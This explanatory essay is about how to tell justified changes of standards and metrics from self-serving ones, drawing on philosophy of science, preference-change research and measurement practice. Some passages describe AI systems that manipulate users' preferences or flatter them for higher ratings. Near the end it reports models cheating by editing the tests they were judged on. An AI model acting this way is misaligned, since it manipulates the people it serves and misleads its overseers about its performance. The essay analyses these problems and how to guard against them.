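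Judging by what Derek wanted at the start would make him miserable for three months for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. It can also stop people from benefiting from second thoughts. A therapy chatbot might keep encouraging someone's unhealthy habits because he still approved of them when he asked for help. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A coding agent has the same weakness when it judges every plan by its present tests, including the faulty ones.

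Judging a system by what the person wants at the end ignores everything he wanted before, so anything the system does to him is acceptable as long as he ends up pleased. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots, where people rate an answer after reading it. A system trained that way can get higher ratings by flattering them.

Month-by-month judging gives a sensible result for Derek, but it fails in another of their examples. Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. He gives it 10 for each round it leaves him alone and −100 for showing him one. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he gives it 100 for showing him more and −100 for stopping. Over three rounds, leaving Bob alone earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

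If the system planned only two rounds ahead, conspiracy theories would earn 0 and leaving Bob alone would earn 20, so he would be safe. But a system that looks only one step ahead has a reason to offer clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious standard allows a plan only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would think it at least as good as having no help. For Derek, that rules out any encouragement, because the Derek who is writing would object. This standard protects people from bad influence, but it would also rule out much teaching and therapy.

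### A change of mind or a careless answer?

In the examples, we are told that Derek's and Bob's wants change, but with real people, someone first has to find out whether their wants have changed.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts, such as the patient's years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and expected extra years of life. Participants could take part in up to five sessions, about two days apart, and made 60 choices in each. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the patients' positions shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The findings cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions.

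On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found similar rates of 10 to 18 percent for controversial cases.

Keswani and colleagues also used each session's choices to estimate how much weight a participant gave each fact. The estimates from two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). The team then split participants at the median twice, once by how steady their answers were and once by how steady their weights were. This put 147 people in the steadier half on both measures, 153 in the less steady half on both, and about 50 in each mixed group.

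People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system that learns from their choices should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow a considered change of mind, but the choices look the same in both cases. The people who were unsteady on both counts kept changing the weights they gave to the facts. A model trained on each person's own answers had a prediction error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one.

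The percentage of changed answers may also fail to distinguish a change of mind from inconsistency. Suppose two participants each see the same pair ten times, twice in each of five sessions. One chooses patient A every time in the first three sessions and patient B every time in the last two. The other goes back and forth within most sessions and also ends with six A's and four B's. Both get a stability score of 6 out of 10, but only the first seems to have changed her mind. If she has, a system should now choose B for her. For the other participant, A is a slightly better guess, though he may have no settled preference.

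Even the first participant might have grown bored and begun using a simpler rule in the fourth session. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's answers changed, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. That should help, although a stated reason can be a rationalization, as the fox's was. The study covered laypeople making imaginary decisions over days, so it can't show how doctors' views change over a career.

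### Objecting to how the standard changed

If there is no goal apart from the standard, a critic can't say that the higher score is false. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he does get what he wants, though the critic can still object to how he came to want it.

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. After exercising, she is full of energy and wants the nudges, even for days when she will be too tired to welcome them. Any rule based only on the scores must treat Diana and Bob alike. Many people would forgive the trainer much more readily than the system that changed Bob, so their objection to that system must rest on something other than the scores.

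The difference may depend on what each person knew and agreed to. If Diana installed the trainer because she knows how she behaves on the couch, she chose the influence herself, as the injured runner did when she took up swimming. Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, and he might well want his old opinions back if he found out that the system showed them to him because a conspiracy theorist would give it higher scores. The verdict on Diana isn't certain either. Carroll and colleagues warn that nudging her against her present wishes may be paternalistic, and the trainer would be harder to defend if somebody else had installed it without asking her.

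The same kind of objection applies to the friend who announced that stalemates count as wins. The two of them had agreed on a rule, and he changed it alone, after the game, in his own favour. If they had both agreed to the change beforehand, she would have nothing to complain about, because nobody can be wrong about what winning ought to mean. But 7×8 is 56 whatever people agree, so if a whole class voted openly before the quiz to make the answer 54, the key would still be wrong.

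## How can a justified change of standard be told from a self-serving one?

Scientists often change a standard after an unexpected result. Over the centuries they have changed what counts as boiling, as a degree of heat and as a polyhedron, and they still learned more about all three. So changing a standard after a bad result isn't always cheating. Philosophers of science have thought hard about how to tell justified changes from self-serving ones, because a researcher with a failing theory is in much the same position as the pupil with the answer key.

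### Popper's rule

Suppose a man claims that all swans are white, and a traveller comes back from Australia with a black one. The man can give up his claim, or he can reply that a bird has to be white to be a swan. If he redefines "swan" this way, no bird can prove him wrong, but his claim can't be used to predict the colour of the next bird.

The philosopher Karl Popper called moves like this conventionalist stratagems. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934), he lists four. Someone defending a theory can add a special assumption to explain an awkward result, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist's reasoning.

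Popper admits that logic can't rule any of these out. A theory's wording alone doesn't show whether its supporters treat it as a claim about the world or as a set of definitions that no result could refute. That depends on what they do when a result goes against them, so he proposes a rule of conduct that scientists should never save a threatened theory in this way. Similarly, a pass mark of 50 looks the same whether a panel chose it to fit the curriculum or an official chose it to fit the results.

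Popper lets scientists change a definition if the change is useful, but they must then examine the theory again as if it were new. He forbids "surreptitious alterations of usage". He accepts a new assumption if it makes the theory rule out more than before.

Popper's example of a bad assumption comes from physics. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. Popper thought this only restored agreement with the experiment, whereas relativity predicted new effects that physicists could look for. The shrinking hypothesis did have testable consequences, as he later conceded, but relativity ruled out more possible results.

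A school that lowers its pass mark from 60 to 50 could follow Popper's rule by treating the exam as a new one with no history. It breaks the rule if it compares this year's pass rate with last year's.

### Lakatos and the hollow cube

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher influenced by Popper, studied the same problem in mathematics. His *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) is set in an invented classroom, where a teacher and his pupils argue about polyhedra (solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids). A cube has 8 corners (V), 12 edges (E) and 6 faces (F), so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The mathematician Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that V − E + F also equals 2 for other polyhedra, and the class believes that it does for all of them.

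A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a cubic hole inside it. The outer and inner cubes together have 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

Another pupil, Delta, replies that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron. He now says a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so Alpha has produced two polyhedra, one inside the other. Alpha then offers two triangular pyramids joined along an edge, which form a single surface and give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge, which excludes the joined pyramids because four faces meet at their shared edge. Lakatos calls this method monster-barring. Alpha finally asks why Delta doesn't simply define a polyhedron as anything for which the formula gives 2. Under that definition, as with the pupil's answer key, the formula could never fail and nobody would learn anything by counting.

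Real mathematicians argued like this too. According to Lakatos, Lhuilier thought of the hollow cube in the 1810s after he noticed crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's collection. In 1890 Jonquières still dismissed it as a pair of polyhedra. Baltzer suggested using the word "polyhedron" only for solids that obey the formula.

Yet the solids that obey the formula do have something else in common. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a blog post, points out that they are the ones whose surface could be stretched into a sphere without tearing. A mathematician can check this without counting corners, so the claim that all such solids give 2 could have been false.

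The idea also explains the exceptions. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each of the same type as a sphere, so its total is 2 + 2 = 4. A picture frame has a hole through the middle, and its 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces give a total of 0. Mathematicians later proved that each further hole lowers the total by 2, so a frame with two openings has a total of −2. Delta's definitions only excluded awkward solids, whereas this idea predicts their totals.

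In his essay on scientific research programmes in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), Lakatos counts a change to a theory as progress if the new version makes unexpected predictions and some of them come true. A teacher who corrects 63 to 64 in her answer key can predict that eight rows of eight chairs will seat 64 people. The pupil's answer of 54 implies that seven rows of eight will seat 54, but anyone who counts the chairs will find 56.

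The test is less useful when somebody changes the goal. A delivery company that used to care only about speed may decide to care about accidents too. That decision doesn't predict anything, but it could still be a good one.

### How thermometers corrected the feelings that first checked them

The sphere gave mathematicians an independent description of what they were studying, but the people who made the first thermometers had no trusted thermometer to check theirs against. Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, tells their story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

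People first judged temperature by how hot things felt. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book of the same name, describes the next stage, the thermoscope, which had no numbers and showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. People had reason to trust it because its fluid rose in things that felt hotter, but they later came to trust it even when it disagreed with touch. For example, if someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope gives the same reading throughout the bowl.

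People trusted the thermoscope only because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Using it to correct that sense wasn't circular, because the thermoscope could have failed to agree. If its fluid had risen in snow and sunk in boiling water, nobody would have kept it. People also had a reason to doubt their hands before they looked at the instrument, since the same bowl had already felt different to each hand. Chang's principle of respect is that a new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but may overrule it in places. He compares this with his own scratched glasses, which let him see well enough to notice the scratches.

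Chang calls the process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on an imperfect earlier one. In one of his examples, Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the mixing vessel warmed or cooled the mixture. To avoid this, the vessel had to start at the mixture's temperature, which was what he was trying to measure. According to NYU's slides, Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading, and repeating.

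Suppose the liquids start at 20 and 60 degrees, the mixture would settle at 50 without the vessel, and the vessel's starting temperature counts for a tenth of the result. With the vessel at 40, the mixture reads 49. Starting the vessel at each new reading then gives 49.9 and 49.99. If Fahrenheit had started from a worse guess of 20, the readings would have been 47, 49.7 and 49.97. Both series approach 50, so the liquids determine the answer whatever the first guess. The pupil copies his own answer into the key, so he gets back whatever he wrote, whether it was 54 or 49.

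Later, makers marked mercury, alcohol and water thermometers at the same freezing and boiling points, but the thermometers gave different readings between those points. In a table from Chang's book that NYU reproduces, alcohol reads 44 degrees and water 26 when mercury reads 50. Nobody could tell which liquid expanded evenly without already having an accurate thermometer.

Henri Victor Regnault, a nineteenth-century French experimenter, avoided this problem by using a less demanding test. He checked whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other when he varied how he built them. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers with different densities of air stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Mercury thermometers had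 failed a test they could have passed, but this didn't prove that air thermometers were right, since thermometers can agree with each other and all be wrong.

Scientists changed one of the thermometer's fixed points after an embarrassing result. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Boiling water was evidently a poor standard, and Henry Cavendish recommended hanging the thermometer in the steam instead. The change was more than a convenient excuse, because the new standard later passed a test that the old one failed. In 1842 François Marcet found that when water boiled at over 105°C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100. The new standard wasn't perfect either, because in the 1880s John Aitken showed that dust-free steam can cool below 100°C without condensing.

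Social measures may not improve so steadily. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that scientists can standardise the meaning of "temperature" but not of patients' "quality of life". One patient may mind pain most, and another may mind being unable to climb the stairs. Two questionnaires can therefore rank the same patients differently without either being faulty. Poverty is probably more like quality of life than like temperature in this respect.

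### Five checks

An outsider who hears that a standard has changed and a score has gone up can borrow from these cases.

The reason for the change should come from the goal, not the result. One way to check is to ask whether the person would have made the same change if the scores had been good. A teacher who spots a misprint would have, but a pupil who just wants a better mark wouldn't. A bad result can still be a good reason to look for a fault. If the ten best pupils in the class all miss question 6, the teacher should reread it, but before changing it she has to find a fault she could explain to someone who hasn't seen the marks. This check misses people who fix only the real faults that hurt their result. For example, a ministry may know of ten real flaws in its unemployment survey and fix only the five that make the figure look too high.

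The change should also apply to both passes and failures, unlike the ministry's repairs. A one-sided audit fails this check even if every correction is right. The direction of past revisions is also evidence. Suppose an honest office's revisions make it look better half the time, a self-serving office's always do, and one office in ten is self-serving. After one favorable revision, the chance that the office is self-serving rises from 10 percent to 18 percent. After five in a row, it is 78 percent. This calculation would be unfair to the owners of a very hard benchmark, where most honest corrections raise scores. A bad rule can also be even-handed, since a pass mark of 3 out of 10 applies to everyone.

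Rescoring old performance under the new standard shows how much of a rise came from the change. Chicago's schools did this when they applied new cut scores to earlier results. Rescoring can't show which standard is better, and it misleads when people would have behaved differently under the new rule. Suppose an exam starts giving 10 of its 100 marks for written working. Last year's pupils averaged 60, but few of them wrote down their working, so rescoring lowers their average to 54. This year's pupils average 62. Some of that 8-point gain may come from pupils writing down working that last year's pupils did in their heads.

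If an improvement is real, it should also show up on a measure that nobody changed. When Oklahoma's proficiency rates jumped, its scores on the national test stayed flat. Comparing against an outside measure is the best check on a rise when the old records are gone, but that measure may cover different skills or share the same weakness. For example, if the questions for two exams have both leaked, marks on both will rise.

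Finally, whoever changes the standard should announce the change and shouldn't gain from it. This check requires no statistics and catches a quiet change like Oklahoma's, but it is weak evidence of whether the new standard is good. A teacher whose class average rises when she corrects 63 to 64 gains from the correction, but she is still right to make it. People with nothing to gain may also know too little to judge a change, as Oklahoma's commissioners apparently did when they approved the lower cut scores.

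These checks address two different questions, so a change can do well on some and badly on others. Rescoring and an unchanged measure help show whether performance improved, while the reason for the change and its even-handedness bear on whether the new standard is better. For example, Epoch AI's corrections made its mathematics benchmark much better without improving the models already tested on it.

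### A classifier that makes fewer mistakes but worse ones

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches machine learning, advises teams to change a metric when it ranks programs in the wrong order. In his example, a company wants to show its users pictures of cats. Classifier A gets 3 percent of pictures wrong and classifier B gets 5 percent wrong, so the metric ranks A higher. But A labels some pornographic pictures as cats and B does not, so the company and its users would much rather have B.

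Ng suggests giving each pornographic picture a weight of 10 or more, and every other picture a weight of 1, when adding up the errors. Suppose the team tests both programs on 1,000 pictures, 20 of them pornographic. With a weight of 10, the total weight is 980 + 200 = 1,180. Program A's weighted errors come to 20 + 100 = 120, and program B's to 50.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
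| Mistakes on 1,000 pictures | 30 | 50 |
| Pornographic pictures among them | 10 | 0 |
| Error rate, every mistake counted once | 3% | 5% |
| Error rate, pornographic pictures counted ten times | 10.2% | 4.2% |

Ng would change the metric after seeing the results, and the change would reverse them. The change is still easy to defend, because even before the test nobody wanted to show users pornography, and anyone could have given that reason without knowing which program made the mistake. The team can rescore both programs with the same new weights. User complaints would provide a measure that nobody had changed.

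The size of the weight is harder to justify. A's weighted errors are 20 plus 10 times the weight, so A wins at a weight of 2, the two programs tie at 3, and B wins above that. The reason for the change supports a weight above 1 but doesn't determine whether it should be 2 or 10, and the engineers who built B would obviously prefer 10. Someone who deals with users could choose the weight before finding out which program it favours.

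B's error rate also falls from 5 to 4.2 percent, although nobody has changed the program. If the company told its users that B had become more accurate, it would be making the pupil's mistake, even though the metric is sound.

Ng gives the same advice for a team that tests on sharp pictures from the internet when its users upload blurry ones from their phones. He treats choosing the target and learning to hit it as separate steps. Separating them is sensible, but the same team usually does both, so someone outside it should check the new target.

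### Choosing test weights after the results

Simonsohn (2017) proposes TWARKing, or "test-weighting after results are known", in a post of that name on the research blog Data Colada. In his course, two tests counted for 40 percent of the grade each and homework for 20. Under his proposal, whichever test a student did better on would count for 45 percent and the other for 35.

A student with 90 on one test, 70 on the other and full marks for homework gets 84 under the old weights (36 + 28 + 20) and 85 under the new ones (40.5 + 24.5 + 20). A student with 80 on both tests and full marks for homework gets 84 either way. Nobody's mark can fall, and anyone with two different test scores gains.

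The weights depend on the results, but the teacher can choose the rule that sets them before seeing any results. He has rewritten the standard if he introduces the rule after marking the tests, but not if he announces it at the start of the course, as a teacher might announce that she will grade on a curve. Either way, a higher class average than the year before would not show that students had learned more.

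Simonsohn's main reason is that he thinks the better score more accurately measures what a student knows. On his tests, he thinks, a student who understands the material can easily be unlucky, but one who doesn't can hardly get lucky. A student with scores of 90 and 70 therefore probably knows more than one with 80 and 80.

That depends on the kind of test. On true-or-false questions, luck helps as often as it hurts, and the rule would reward good luck. If luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (a standard deviation of 10), two tests of the same knowledge will differ by about 11 points on average, and the student gains about half a point without knowing any more. A teacher could check whether students' better or worse scores in one course better predict their marks in the next.

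Simonsohn also calculated what his students' final grades would have been under the new weights. Their class ranks changed, but the students who would have moved up were no more in favour of the new weights than the others. In a poll of 92 students, 70 percent were in favour and 15 percent against. Students with more uneven scores liked the change slightly more, and stronger students liked it somewhat less, so the vote wasn't quite free of self-interest. But he thinks the students couldn't predict whether they would gain.

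He also claims that students who do badly on the first test will work harder for the second if they know they can make the bad score count for less. He planned to try this the next semester, but without assigning students to the two rules at random, so if his students did better, he couldn't be sure that the weights were the reason.

### Setting the rule afterwards so that nobody can game it

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, David Manheim (2020) discusses choosing part of a metric after everyone has acted. A hospital that doesn't know which figures will count can't concentrate on those and neglect the rest.

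Suppose a regulator scores hospitals on waiting times, infections and patients' reports. Hospital A has put all its effort into waiting times and scores 90, 60 and 60, while hospital B scores 70 on each. With equal weights, both average 70. If waiting times count for half and the others for a quarter each, A gets 75 and B still gets 70. If waiting times count for a fifth and the others for two-fifths each, A gets 66.

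Setting the weights late stops A from knowing what its strategy will earn, but it lets whoever sets them pick the winner. The reason for setting them late comes from the goal and precedes the results, but the particular weights can still be chosen to suit those results. Manheim recognises the risk of unfairness and corruption, and warns that measures designed entirely after the event often just justify decisions already made.

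He therefore suggests leaving only some parts open, such as the weights or the option of dropping a measure that people have gamed. The hospitals should know this beforehand, since the threat of losing a measure may discourage gaming. The process should be transparent, and someone who isn't directly involved should make the decision. The regulator can also commit in January to a random draw in December. If a die decides which of three published sets of weights will apply, A can't rely on the generous one and the regulator can't choose it as a favour.

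Weights drawn at random may match the goal less well than weights chosen with care. Hospitals also learn late how they did, and they may find the draw arbitrary. Scores from different years can't be compared directly either. If the draw gives more weight to waiting times this year and to infections next year, A's score can fall by 9 points with no change in its care. The regulator would have to publish all three component scores so that outsiders could apply the same weights to both years.

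The pupil chooses his own rule after the results. Under Manheim's proposal, the rule is also set after the results, but the people it will judge have no say in it.

### Practical safeguards

An organisation can make it easier for outsiders to apply these checks by preparing before anyone needs them.

Whoever runs a test can register the scoring rule in advance by writing down the measure, the standard and any exclusions, and giving a dated copy to someone else before the results come in. Suppose a school tries a useless reading programme and tracks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent chance of looking impressive by luck. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will. If the school names one measure beforehand, the chance that this measure will look impressive is only 5 percent.

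A registered rule can be bad, so the school should also register how it will correct mistakes. It might say that two teachers who haven't seen the marks will review any question that most of the best pupils miss. METR already had a usual rule for handling cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could see that it hadn't picked one to suit the model.

When a standard changes, publishing the old and new series together, as Britain did for unemployment in 1982, lets readers compare results under both standards. The two series should overlap long enough to cover ordinary variation. For youth unemployment, which rises and falls with the seasons, that means at least a year. Producing both series costs extra when it requires two surveys, but almost nothing when it only requires applying two pass marks to the same test scores.

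Reviewers can judge disputed answers without knowing who wrote them or how the original marker scored them. A teacher could give a colleague 20 answers marked right and 20 marked wrong, shuffled and with the names and marks removed. The colleague has no way to favour a particular pupil, and she will find undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures. Hiding the results doesn't rule out every influence, since Oklahoma's panels had still seen a target range.

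Tests should also stay outside the control of whoever is taking them. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, making the tests read-only greatly reduced cheating by a model that had cheated mostly by editing them, but models could still tailor their code to the tests they had read.

Fresh tests help with that, but they become predictable. Manheim notes that secrecy works less well as people work out what earns a reward, and that even with a new exam every year, pupils have an advantage if they know which kinds of question usually come up.
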